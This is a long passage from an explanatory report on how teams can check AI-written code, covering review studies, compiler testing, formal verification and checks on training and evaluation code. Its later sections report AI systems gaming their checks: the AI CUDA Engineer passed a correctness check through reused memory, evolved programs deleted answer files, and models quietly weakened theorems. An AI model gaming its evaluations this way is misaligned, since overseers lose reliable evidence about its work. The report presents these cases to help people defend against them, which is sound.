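Le and colleagues considered this substantial agreement, and by the usual statistical measures it is. The first row is more worrying for a team that relies on a single reviewer, because the outcome on 71 patches could have depended on who reviewed them, even if the only difference was that one person was unsure. Each developer judged 27 patches in about an hour, or roughly one every two minutes, so more time might have resolved some of the disagreements. But the developers had a correct patch to compare each one with, which a reviewer of new code does not.

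*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) found higher agreement. Three students judged each of 174 patches and were unanimous on 153. But the tools' authors had already labelled all 174 correct, and three people are more likely to be unanimous than five.

The people who built the tools sometimes labeled patches differently from the independent developers. According to *Decided or Open?* (2026), the developers were unanimous on 118 patches, and the tool builders' labels differed on 13 of them. The tool builders had left seven of the 13 undecided and contradicted the developers on the other six.

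### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project may not want a patch even if it is correct. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them.

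The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68 percent of them. Some rejections of AI patches therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between reviewers. After allowing for this, METR estimated that maintainers would still reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Later Claude models mostly improved on code quality, and GPT-5 was noticeably weaker in that area.

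The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share would probably be different now. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what models can do. Still, many patches that passed the tests were not ready to merge, even though the changes were small (the human fixes in the sample averaged about 17 lines).

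### Is code harder to review when a model wrote it?

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that reviewers can too easily skip understanding the code. Programmers working without AI usually get stuck if they try to change a complicated program they don't understand. When an agent makes the change and the tests pass, nothing forces the reviewer to understand it. Reviewers must instead judge their own understanding, which people often do badly. In one psychology study, students overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

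Spinellis adds that human programmers make many different kinds of mistake, and a colleague who thinks differently may notice them. A model generates what is likely to come next, so even its faulty code tends to look right. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system and check its work less carefully, makes these faults harder to catch.

Experiments support only part of the argument. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reviewing code with planted faults. Some saw a section labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, and others saw it unlabelled. Those who saw the label examined the section no less closely and spent more time on it. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers relax when they're told a model wrote the code. But because the code was the same in both conditions, the experiment can't show whether faults in real model-written code are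 harder to see.

There is better evidence that an automated review steers people's attention. Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted defects. The developers did some reviews without help, started others from a review by GPT-4, and started the rest from a review that correctly listed every planted defect. They kept 89 percent of the points in GPT-4's reviews, and they looked mainly at the parts of the code that an automated review mentioned. With GPT-4's help they found more low-severity defects but not more high-severity ones. Neither kind of automated review saved time, because developers still had to check each comment.

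The results show that GPT-4 directed where developers looked, not that it made them worse at finding serious defects. That becomes a problem when the serious defect is elsewhere in the code. An easy precaution is for the human reviewer to read the most important parts of the code before seeing the AI's comments.

METR's maintainers rejected many of the patches without knowing who had written them, so plausible code can fail a careful review by people who know the project well. None of these experiments directly tested Spinellis's point about understanding, which would require asking reviewers to explain the code they had just approved. A team can ask its own reviewers to do this without running an experiment, and a reviewer who can't explain what a change does when its input is wrong hasn't finished reviewing it.

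### How well models review code

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches for the web framework Django. All the patches had passed SWE-bench's tests, but after applying stronger tests and checking the labels, the researchers considered 55 wrong and 35 correct. The reviewing model could read the project and run its own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix.

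| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

The best setting missed nearly half of the wrong patches but raised few false alarms. Greater effort helped, partly because some low-effort reviews approved a patch with almost no checking. The researchers repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews and got the same verdict every time, so asking again did not help.

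The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the researchers work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers, but the result is unfavourable to such reviewers.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found even weaker performance in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They asked recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished implementations were correct, without saying who had written them. The models were right 53 percent of the time, close to chance.

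Missed mistakes also affected later work. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. When a mistake went unnoticed, the next request failed about twice as often. Agents completed 51 percent of the chains without help, and 59 percent when an outside check flagged failed requests and they had one chance to repair each. The check did not explain the fault, so it helped by correctly identifying which requests had failed.

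Reports from workplaces are more favourable but give less evidence about defects. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers said that an AI reviewer saved them time. The reviewer also found the planted bugs in 15 short and medium pieces of code, though the bugs were fairly easy to catch. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, generally preferred to have an AI review ready before they started reviewing, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

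### Whether a model misses its own mistakes

The separately written programs discussed earlier often failed on the same inputs. This suggests that a model reviewing code may also miss the mistakes it tends to make when writing it. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested this with models that modernised old code and then judged whether their own changes had preserved its behaviour. The behaviour had changed in 262 cases, and the models approved 31.7 percent of them. Most of the changes they missed involved how the program handled numbers.

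The models varied widely around this average. Five missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20 and 100 percent. The models that wrote the best code were not the best at reviewing it. One model changed the code's behaviour in 65 percent of its attempts but recognised every error, while another changed it in 42 percent and recognised none. A team therefore has to test a model's reviewing separately from its coding, using changes the team already knows are wrong.

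*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) similarly found that reviewing its own drafts helped OpenAI's Codex but not Claude, possibly because Claude had already done more checking while writing. Reviewers allowed to edit the code sometimes broke a correct program by tidying up a delicate boundary case. It is safer to have the reviewer only report problems, let the author make the changes, and then rerun the tests.

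Having a different model review the work can help, but it has to be a good model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work (ten of code, the rest tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's leading model found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. A small, cheap model from another company was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

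A reviewer's instructions may matter as much as which model does the review. The proof attempts described earlier suggest that asking for an input that violates a specific guarantee can reveal bugs that a general request for a review misses.

### How much a team can read

Suppose an engineer added 50 lines of code a day in 2024 and now, with agents, adds 2,250, the 45-fold increase that Anthropic reported. A colleague who can inspect 150 lines an hour would have needed 20 minutes to review a day's code in 2024 and would need 15 hours now. A formal inspection by a team of four would take 60 person-hours, plus preparation. Two hours of careful reading a day would cover 300 lines, or 13 percent of the new code.

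Reading faster isn't a good way to keep up with a growing volume of code. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that people who review code all day get tired and start approving everything. Honeycomb's pull requests had roughly doubled in a year, while its engineering staff grew by about 40 percent. Its security controls require a person to review every change, so it had a large backlog.

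An AI reviewer could help the colleague decide where to spend the two hours. If the 2,250 lines arrive as patches of 17 lines, there are about 132 patches. Shen and colleagues calculated that stronger tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the ordinary ones. Applying that share, and Opus's results at high effort, gives the following:

| | Wrong patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
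| Arriving each day | 22 | 110 |
| Rejected by the AI reviewer | 12 | 6 |
| Accepted by the AI reviewer | 10 | 104 |

The AI reviews would cost about $16. The colleague could read the 306 lines in the 18 rejected patches in almost exactly two hours, and two thirds of the patches would have a real fault. But if the colleague read nothing else, ten wrong patches a day would get through.

In another hour or so, the colleague could read ten of the accepted patches, chosen at random. This would give about a 62 percent chance of finding at least one wrong patch, assuming the colleague recognises a wrong patch on sight. Over a few weeks, these checks would show how much the AI reviewer misses in the team's own code, which matters more than its score on Django. The colleague should also read some patches where a mistake would do more harm, such as changes to payment rules rather than screen layouts.

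Some teams at Honeycomb avoid part of the review queue by having several engineers direct an agent together. They discuss the code as the agent writes it, so more than one person understands the change when it is finished, and the session counts as the required review. This approach takes up several people's time at once, and Honeycomb has found that it works best on new projects.

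## Whether generated code can go unread, as compiler output does

A team that can read only a small part of the code its agents write could stop reading it altogether. People who expect this to become normal often point to compilers. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand and distrusted compiler output, but today hardly anyone reads it. On this view, people will soon read and edit only their requests to a model, and leave the resulting Python or C unread as they now do with machine instructions.

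### How programmers came to trust Fortran

Some early distrust was about the use of computer time. Hasker recounts in *The Replay of Program Derivations* that when Don Gillies wrote a simple assembler for John von Neumann's computer, von Neumann objected to using a scientific instrument for clerical work.

By 1954 programmers had better grounds for doubting automatic programming. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the Fortran compiler, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that the systems of the time made a computer run five to ten times slower. Their promoters had also credited some of them with an almost human understanding of what users needed. The Fortran team feared that customers would reject a compiler whose programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. When the team presented its plans to IBM's customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most didn't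 believe that compiled programs could be efficient.

The Fortran team therefore put most of its effort into making compiled programs run fast, and the compiled code often looked nothing like the source. The compiled code contained jumps that matched no Fortran statement. The same loop statement might produce no instructions in one place and many scattered instructions in another. Even the people who wrote the compiler were often astonished by its output.

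According to Backus and Heising's *FORTRAN* (1964), users inspected the compiled programs, found them acceptable and slowly began to use Fortran for more of their work. In April 1958, a year after the release, a survey of 26 computer installations found that over half of them used Fortran for more than half of their problems.

These doubts were mainly about speed, which anyone could check by timing a compiled program against a hand-written one. The main doubt about a model's code is whether it is correct, which no equally simple measurement can settle. Fortran also had bugs, which customers reported by telegram, letter and telephone. The team tracked them down and sent correction cards to every installation until late summer 1957.

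Users also found that they could fix their own mistakes without reading machine instructions. Backus et al. (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, describe a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions. The output was wrong, but the programmer studied it, found the faulty Fortran statement, rewrote it and recompiled. Writing the program by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging time.

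### What the trust depended on

Feather defined compilation as a final step in which the compiler receives all the relevant information at the start, needs no help along the way, and produces output that nobody modifies. Agent-written code rarely fits this definition because people and other agents keep editing it. The definition doesn't explain why it was safe to leave the compiler's output alone, but four features of compilers do.

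The first is that a programming language has a defined meaning, so people can tell when a compiler is wrong. An English prompt usually has several reasonable readings, as the octal function showed. A model can follow one of them faithfully and still produce the wrong program.

Programming languages have gaps in their meaning too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) explains that the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may produce anything. One of them is exceeding the largest value of an ordinary signed integer. Several compilers therefore treat "x + 1 is greater than x" as always true, although on most machines the largest integer plus one wraps around to a negative number. In another case, programmers accidentally introduced an undefined operation while reorganising some code, which led the compiler to remove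 a security check. C programmers can look up where these gaps are, but nobody has such a list for English.

Compilation is also repeatable. The same source, compiler and settings normally produce the same instructions, so test results from one build should apply to the next. A model can produce different code each time it is given the same prompt. A team could remove the randomness from a model's output, but rewording one sentence of the prompt might still change unrelated parts of the program. Model developers also withdraw old models, and a replacement may make different choices where the prompt leaves out details.

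Heavy shared use also helped. When one customer found a fault in the Fortran compiler, the correction protected everyone's later programs. Millions of people share the leading models, but each person receives a different program. If a model writes an octal function that overflows, the team can fix that function but can't send out a correction that stops the model from making the same mistake elsewhere. Further training may only make the mistake rarer.

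The last feature is the small distance between source and result. The distance was small because the programmer had already decided what to compute and the compiler decided only how, even though Fortran's output often didn't resemble the source. A model asked to "add octal parsing" has to decide both what to compute and how.

A team can also get some of these features from a verified specification. Henniger and colleagues argue that people almost never need to read the code that a model writes for Djinnlang, because the verified specification determines the output. The source therefore has a defined meaning, and the program gives the same results whichever model writes it.

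Proving that a program's output is correct does not make the rest of its behaviour repeatable. GPT-6 Astra's first verified data compressor crashed after about a tenth of a second on test files of one to four megabytes because it ran out of the memory reserved for function calls. Its optimised version handled the same files. The proof covered the compressor's output but not the computer's memory limit, so even a fully proved program needs to be run on inputs of realistic size.

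### Testing compilers with random programs

Programmers trust compilers even though compilers contain many bugs. Sun, Le and colleagues examined about 50,000 bugs in two of the most widely used compilers (*Toward Understanding Compiler Bugs in GCC and LLVM*).

Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that finds such bugs by differential testing. It works as follows:

1. Csmith generates a random C program.
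2. Several compilers translate it.
3. A test harness runs each translation, which prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of the program's variables.
4. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

The comparison works only if the program has a single right result. Csmith therefore has to avoid undefined behaviour and results that depend on choices C leaves to the compiler, such as the evaluation order of a function's arguments.

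Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to block a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The version of GCC shipped with one Ubuntu Linux release mistranslated a five-line function that tested whether 1 was greater than 255, so that it returned true. Twenty-three of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off, which is a common precaution.

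Many of these bugs had survived because they required unusual combinations of language features that the compilers' fixed test suites didn't include. Testing and repair cut the rate of wrong translations from 7.5 percent in LLVM 2.4 to 0.0002 percent in LLVM 2.8, as measured in an experiment with a million random programs. By 2019, a million Csmith programs could run overnight without exposing a fault in LLVM, though it may still have had bugs that appear only in kinds of program Csmith can't generate.

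Csmith also tested CompCert, the verified C compiler whose proof was several times as long as the compiler. It found six bugs in the front end that made CompCert produce wrong code. The front end reads the C source, and the proof did not cover it at the time. Another problem came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler caught the oversized numbers.

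Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith and found no wrong translations in the middle of the compiler, which is covered by proofs. The other compilers had many bugs in that part. This is strong evidence that a proof prevents the faults it covers, but the bugs in CompCert's front end show that it does little for the code next to it.

Teams can test an agent's program the same way, by running two versions on random inputs and comparing the outputs, but a majority vote is less reliable for agents' programs than for compilers. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result, perhaps because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. But in the Launch Interceptor experiment, many agents made the same mistake about circles.

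A million successful tests of a program that a model wrote are also evidence about only that program, so the team has to start again with the next one. The same number of successful tests of a compiler would be evidence about the next program it translates.

### Checking each translation

In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each output of a compiler instead of the compiler itself. After every compilation, a separate tool tries to prove that the compiled instructions match the source code. For example, if the compiler has replaced "x times 8" with a left shift of three binary places, the tool must show that both give the same result for every x.

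The compiler can then be complicated or even unreliable without putting the program at risk. If the tool can't complete a proof, it rejects that translation, even if the translation is correct. The seL4 team later used this approach to show that the compiled kernel matched the verified C code, so they no longer had to trust the C compiler.

Translation validation, which checks each output, suits models because nobody can prove that a model will handle every request correctly. The same check also works whichever model wrote the output, which matters because developers replace their models every few months. Examples include Theorem's proofs that translated textbook statements matched the originals, and Djinnlang's proofs.

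But the tool has to compare the output with a source that has a defined meaning, such as a formal specification or, when an agent rewrites an old program, the old program. If the user gives only an English prompt, somebody first has to turn it into a specification and check that the specification matches what the user meant.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how a model could write a program together with a proof, a proof checker could accept the proof, and a verified compiler could translate the program. The user would then have to trust only the specification and the proof checker. However, the paper warns that models can silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

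In Djinnlang, a model can still write a bad proof, but it can't replace the theorems it has to prove with easier ones. Before each check, the translator generates the theorems again from the specification and requires them to appear word for word in the model's file. It also rejects any file containing commands that would let the model assume something without proving it.

### Hidden changes in a compiler

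Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave a famous reason not to rely on reading source code alone. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson described an attack on the C compiler:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
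3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and removes both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, so reading all of it would not reveal the attack. But the installed compiler still adds the password to the login program and both changes to every new compiler.

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling to check whether a compiler came from its supposed source code. Suppose a team suspects compiler A and has its source. The team first compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, B. The result should behave like A, although its instructions differ because B generated them. The team then uses this new version of A to compile the same source. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the second result should match it bit for bit.

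A difference needs explaining, but it doesn't prove an attack, since something as harmless as a date stored in the file could cause it. The method requires repeatable compilation and a compiler B without the same hidden change. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source. The source could still contain something harmful, but a reader can now find it there.

This method doesn't carry over to the model itself, because a language model has no readable source that defines how it should behave, and two models trained in similar ways will not match bit for bit. But the practice of checking a suspect tool with one that has a different origin does carry over. If an agent writes both a program and the verifier that approves it, the approval may be worthless.

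Djinnlang's translator is written in Djinnlang, so Henniger and colleagues needed another translator to get started. They had a model write a temporary one in Python, checked its output by hand, and had a second model produce the permanent translator. Both translators generated exactly the same theorems about the permanent one, which then rechecked its own proof. An error common to both could still go undetected, so the result depends partly on the check by hand. A third translator from another team would provide the kind of comparison Wheeler proposed.

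### Changing the specification and replaying the steps

Programmers can ignore compiled code partly because they never maintain it. They change the source and compile again. *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (Green, Luckham, Balzer and colleagues, 1983), a study for the US Air Force, proposed treating specifications the same way, so that programmers would change the specification and generate the code again. It argued that software was hard to maintain because programmers discarded the reasoning that led to the code and then patched code they had already optimised.

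Optimisation spreads information that a specification states once across the code. The specification of the octal function might say that no result exceeds 32,767, which is 77777 in octal. An optimised program could therefore read only five digits, store each result in two bytes, and leave out a check in another file. If the limit later rises, only one number in the specification has to change, but somebody who has only the code must find all three places.

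Green and colleagues wanted a computer to record every step from the specification to the program, along with the reason for it. To make a change, a developer would edit the specification, have the computer replay the steps, and revise only those that no longer worked or made sense. Green and colleagues expected this to take a small percentage of the effort of the first implementation.

Hasker built a replay system called ReFocus and identified three ways a replayed step could go wrong. The system might fail to find the part of the new specification that the step referred to. A condition for applying the step might no longer hold. Or the step might appear to succeed but lead to an unacceptable program, such as one that was too slow.

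Detailed records were brittle, since renaming a rule could stop the replay. A general step such as "simplify" survived more changes, but the computer had to work out the details again. If users had to repair too many steps, they could finish sooner by redoing the work by hand. ReFocus produced useful results on small and medium-sized problems, such as breaking a document into words.

Somebody also had to record the reasons. Green and colleagues accepted that developers might at first have to state both the steps and the reasons themselves. Shrobe, Katz and Davis explain in *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)* (2015) that programmers avoid recording reasons because it interrupts their work and benefits somebody else, perhaps years later.

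Shrobe and colleagues built a prototype assistant that asked the user for reasons only when there was a real choice to make. In one session it asked whether to process an image row by row or column by column. The user chose rows and explained that the computer stores the pixels of each row together in memory. The assistant recorded the choice and the reason.

Language models make replay easier because they can follow a general instruction and work out the details. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how its author, who already had a proof about one compiler step, asked Claude to prove a different step correct with the same technique. Claude wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in four days, with some guidance in English. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand. Models later adapted the new proof to a stronger theorem and to a more complex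 language, though with some frustration. Hasker had studied the same kind of reuse under the name "derivation by analogy".

In that project, a proof checker could reject a failed adaptation. Without one, Hasker's third kind of failure becomes the most worrying, because a model rarely stops when an old step no longer fits, and its output may still look finished.

Models also make it easier to record reasons. A conversation with a coding agent already contains many of the user's decisions, although they may be buried among failed attempts and error messages. The agent could add a line to a decision file whenever the user answers a question, and the user could correct it immediately. The record also becomes useful sooner than it did for earlier programmers, since the agent can read it the next morning when it starts a new session without the old conversation.

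### Keeping the code, the specification or both

Most teams keep an agent's code and discard the prompts. With a compiler, the equivalent would be deleting the source code and editing the machine instructions directly. Python is much easier to read than machine instructions, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the team still loses its record of what it asked for.

| What the team keeps | How it makes a change | Main advantage | Main risk |
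|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | An agent edits the code | Behaviour that nobody mentions usually stays the same | The reasons disappear, and later changes build on unnoticed mistakes |
| Specification only | Someone edits the specification and a model writes the code again | The description stays up to date | Anything left unspecified may change |
| Both | Someone edits the specification and an agent makes the code match | A mismatch can reveal a mistake in either | The two may drift apart |

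Agents completed 51 percent of Cuadron and Gupta's 20-request chains without help, which shows the risk of keeping only the code. An agent would match that result if it succeeded on each request 96.7 percent of the time, independently of the others (0.967²⁰ ≈ 0.51). At that rate, it would complete only about 3 percent of 100-request chains. Real failures are not independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how an agent that almost always handles a single change correctly can still damage a program over a year of changes.

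Regenerating the code avoids building on old mistakes, but it reopens every decision that the specification left to the model. If there are 20 such decisions, all independent, and the model has a 90 percent chance of repeating each one, the chance that it repeats all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. One version of the octal function might accept "-17" and the next reject it. Customers who relied on the first version would see this as a bug, even though both versions fit the specification.

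Regenerating code can also be expensive. Djinnlang's own translator has a specification of 4,088 lines, and GPT-6 Astra took several days to write and prove the program, at an estimated cost of $1,950. Djinnlang is designed to make code disposable, but because of this expense, its tools don't overwrite an existing implementation unless the user forces them to.

Keeping both the specification and the code is usually the best choice for software that has to last, provided the team keeps the specification up to date. Hasker noted that maintainers may skip this when they are under pressure to move on to the next job. An agent can do most of the updating, but it shouldn't rewrite the specification to match whatever the code now does, because that would turn new bugs into requirements. A safer order is to change the specification first, have a person approve the change, and then let the agent edit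 the code. Running the old and new programs on the same inputs will show whether anything else changed.

### A parser whose developer rarely reads the code

Some developers already leave code unread. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program that parses Bash and PowerShell commands. The AI assistant Netclaw uses it when deciding whether a command matches one the user has already approved. If ShellSyntaxTree parses a command incorrectly, Netclaw may run something the user never approved. Thousands of Netclaw installations depend on this code, and Stannard rarely reviews any of it. OpenAI's Codex had been working on it unattended for about two and a half days when Stannard wrote the article.

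Stannard gives three conditions for working this way:

- **A narrow task.** The parser reports how a command is structured, but not whether it is safe. When a command is too complex to analyse, the parser warns the program that called it.
- **Cheap checking.** A collection of thousands of commands with expected results runs in under a minute, and the whole collection runs again after every change to the parser.
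- **Fast feedback.** Stannard also develops Netclaw, so new versions of the parser go into it quickly, and any failure that appears there becomes another test.

These conditions replace some of what let programmers leave compiler output unread. The narrow task leaves fewer decisions to the model, and the growing collection of tests preserves what the developer learns from each failure, much as Fortran's correction cards did. Stannard spends time on specifications and examples instead of reading the generated code, but still reads the guide for programmers who use the parser.

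The tests are weakest on unusual commands, where the security risk is greatest. The Bash examples came from commands AI models issued in Netclaw, and the PowerShell examples cover the same kinds of use, so both sets represent ordinary use. Csmith found hundreds of compiler bugs by trying combinations that ordinary test suites lacked, and an attacker could look for unusual commands in the same way. The warning about complex commands helps only if the parser detects the complexity. Stannard could reduce this risk without reading the code by randomly generating unusual commands and comparing the parser's results with those of a separately written parser.

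Stannard doesn't recommend leaving most AI-written code unread. Applications for ordinary users handle personal data and passwords and connect to many other systems, which makes them hard to check without a lot of work. A team can still look for parts of such an application that meet the three conditions, such as a file converter with a precise specification and no network access. It could leave that part unread and use the time saved to read the code that handles passwords.

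## Checking code that trains and evaluates AI models

Stannard could leave a parser's code unread partly because thousands of commands came with expected results. The main output of code that trains a language model can't be checked this way, because nobody knows in advance how good the finished model should be. If the model solves 61 percent of a benchmark's tasks, code without mistakes might have produced the same score, or 64 percent.

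Mistakes in this code often make a model slightly worse without stopping the program. In October 2024, developers found one in Transformers, a widely used library for training language models. Hugging Face, which maintains the library, explained the mistake in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024). A computer often lacks the memory to process all the examples for one training step together, so the program splits them into groups and combines the results. The combined result should be the same as if all the examples were processed at once. But the library averaged the model's error within each group, then gave each group equal weight when averaging across groups, even if their sizes differed.

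Suppose one group has 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) with an average error of 3, and another has 90 tokens with an average error of 1. The correct average is (10 × 3 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.2. The faulty method averages the two group averages, (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so each token in the small group counts nine times as much as each token in the large one. Models trained this way still learned, so the fault was easy to miss. Users noticed it because the errors changed when they switched the grouping on or off.

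Engineers can repeat an ordinary test in seconds, but a large training run can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so they rarely repeat one to find out whether a disappointing result was due to chance. Evaluation scores are also noisy. If a benchmark has 500 tasks and a model would solve 60 percent of all tasks of that kind, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A bug that lowers the score by one point would be hard to detect in a single evaluation.

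A mistake can also affect later models, because the same code affects how developers train and judge them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes research as a chain of steps in which a failure anywhere can hold up the whole process. Models now do much of this work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

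### Which kinds of research code have a usable specification

| Code | What it does | What a team can specify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Collects, filters and orders training data | No benchmark question appears in the data; each label stays with its example | Which data will produce the best model |
| Training loop | Adjusts the model to reduce its errors | The formula for each adjustment | How good the finished model should be |
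| GPU kernel | Performs one calculation quickly on a graphics processor | The output matches a slower reference program | How fast the calculation could be |
| Reward function | Scores the model's attempts during training | The right scores for sample attempts | Whether a high score always means good work |
| Evaluation harness | Runs a benchmark and calculates the score | How to count every possible outcome | Whether the score measures the intended ability |

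GPU kernels have the most useful specification, a simple reference program that a team can compare with a new kernel by differential testing. The comparison needs a tolerance for rounding, because a kernel that adds numbers in a different order gets a slightly different total. The proofs described earlier for ordinary libraries covered single-threaded programs, but a kernel usually runs on thousands of threads.

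Engineers can check a training loop without knowing the right result of any one run, by comparing runs that should agree. Processing the examples in groups should give the same result as processing them together, and users caught the fault in Transformers by making this comparison. Stopping a run and resuming it from a saved copy should also make no difference beyond rounding. Engineers can test both on a tiny model in minutes, before paying for the full run.

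It is easier to check whether a data pipeline has damaged its data than whether the resulting data is good for training. If a program shuffles a million examples but leaves their labels in the original order, a test that follows a few marked examples through the pipeline will reveal the mismatch. Such a test can't show whether a filter has removed too many informal conversations, because how many is too many depends on what the model needs to learn.

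The reward function is the hardest to specify because it is an attempt to write down what the developers want. Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening whatever earns a high score, so any mistake in the scoring becomes part of what the model learns to do. Developers can test the function on attempts they have already judged, including bad attempts that look good, but training will soon produce attempts unlike these.

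It is easy to specify how an evaluation harness should count results. For example, OpenAI explains that the harness for SWE-bench Verified runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other should pass both before and after. But a harness can count correctly and still give a misleading score if the tasks are faulty. OpenAI stopped using Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited Pro too and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that such flaws can distort safety decisions and research priorities.

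### Programs that evolved to maximise a score

Researchers saw the danger of faulty scoring long before language models. GenProg, an evolutionary program search system, produced PHP patches that could change the script that evaluated them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects other cases from the researchers who witnessed them.

In one experiment, researchers scored programs by how close their output was to the right answers, which they had stored in text files. After several generations, many plainly broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the answer files. The scoring code gave full marks when it found no file to compare with, so every other program in the population then got a perfect score too.

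In another case, from a 1997 class at the University of Texas, students' programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player made moves extremely far away. Opponents that tried to store a board large enough to include the distant square ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss, so the player won often without learning to play the game well.

If crashes or missing answer files raise the score, a search makes them common. Both scoring rules look reasonable at first because a player that crashes probably should lose, and a missing answer file is normally a rare accident.

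### The AI CUDA Engineer

The same problem affected a widely publicised result from February 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system combined language models with evolutionary search to write GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. Sakana reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a standard library for training models. Such gains would have made training much cheaper.

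Within about a day, outside programmers had rerun some of the kernels and found that the fastest results were wrong. One kernel, supposedly about 150 times faster than PyTorch, was about three times slower when it did the whole calculation. Their reconstruction of how it had passed the correctness check went roughly as follows:

1. The harness ran the PyTorch reference program, which put the right answer in memory.
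2. It then released that memory for reuse without erasing it.
3. The new kernel asked for memory for its own output and received the same block, with the right answer still in it.
4. The kernel did only part of the calculation and left the rest of the block alone.
5. The harness compared the block with the right answer and found that they matched.

Sakana confirmed that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana also found that the system had exploited faults in some of the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, credited the readers who had found the problem, strengthened its harness and said it would revise the paper. Later in 2025, Lange, Sun, Prasad and colleagues at Sakana published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, with a new benchmark that tests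 kernels under more varied conditions.

The correction came quickly because Sakana had published the kernels, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor could run them. A laboratory that uses a kernel only internally doesn't have outsiders to test it. It could catch the same fault by filling the output memory with meaningless values before each run, so that any part the kernel skips is obviously wrong.

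A rough calculation can also show that a speed-up is impossible. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 tables of four-byte numbers. Reading both tables and writing the result moves about 200 million bytes. A processor that can move two trillion bytes a second needs at least 0.1 milliseconds for this, however the kernel is written. If the harness reports 0.02 milliseconds, either the timing is wrong or the kernel isn't doing all the work.

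### How well agents do AI research work in 2026

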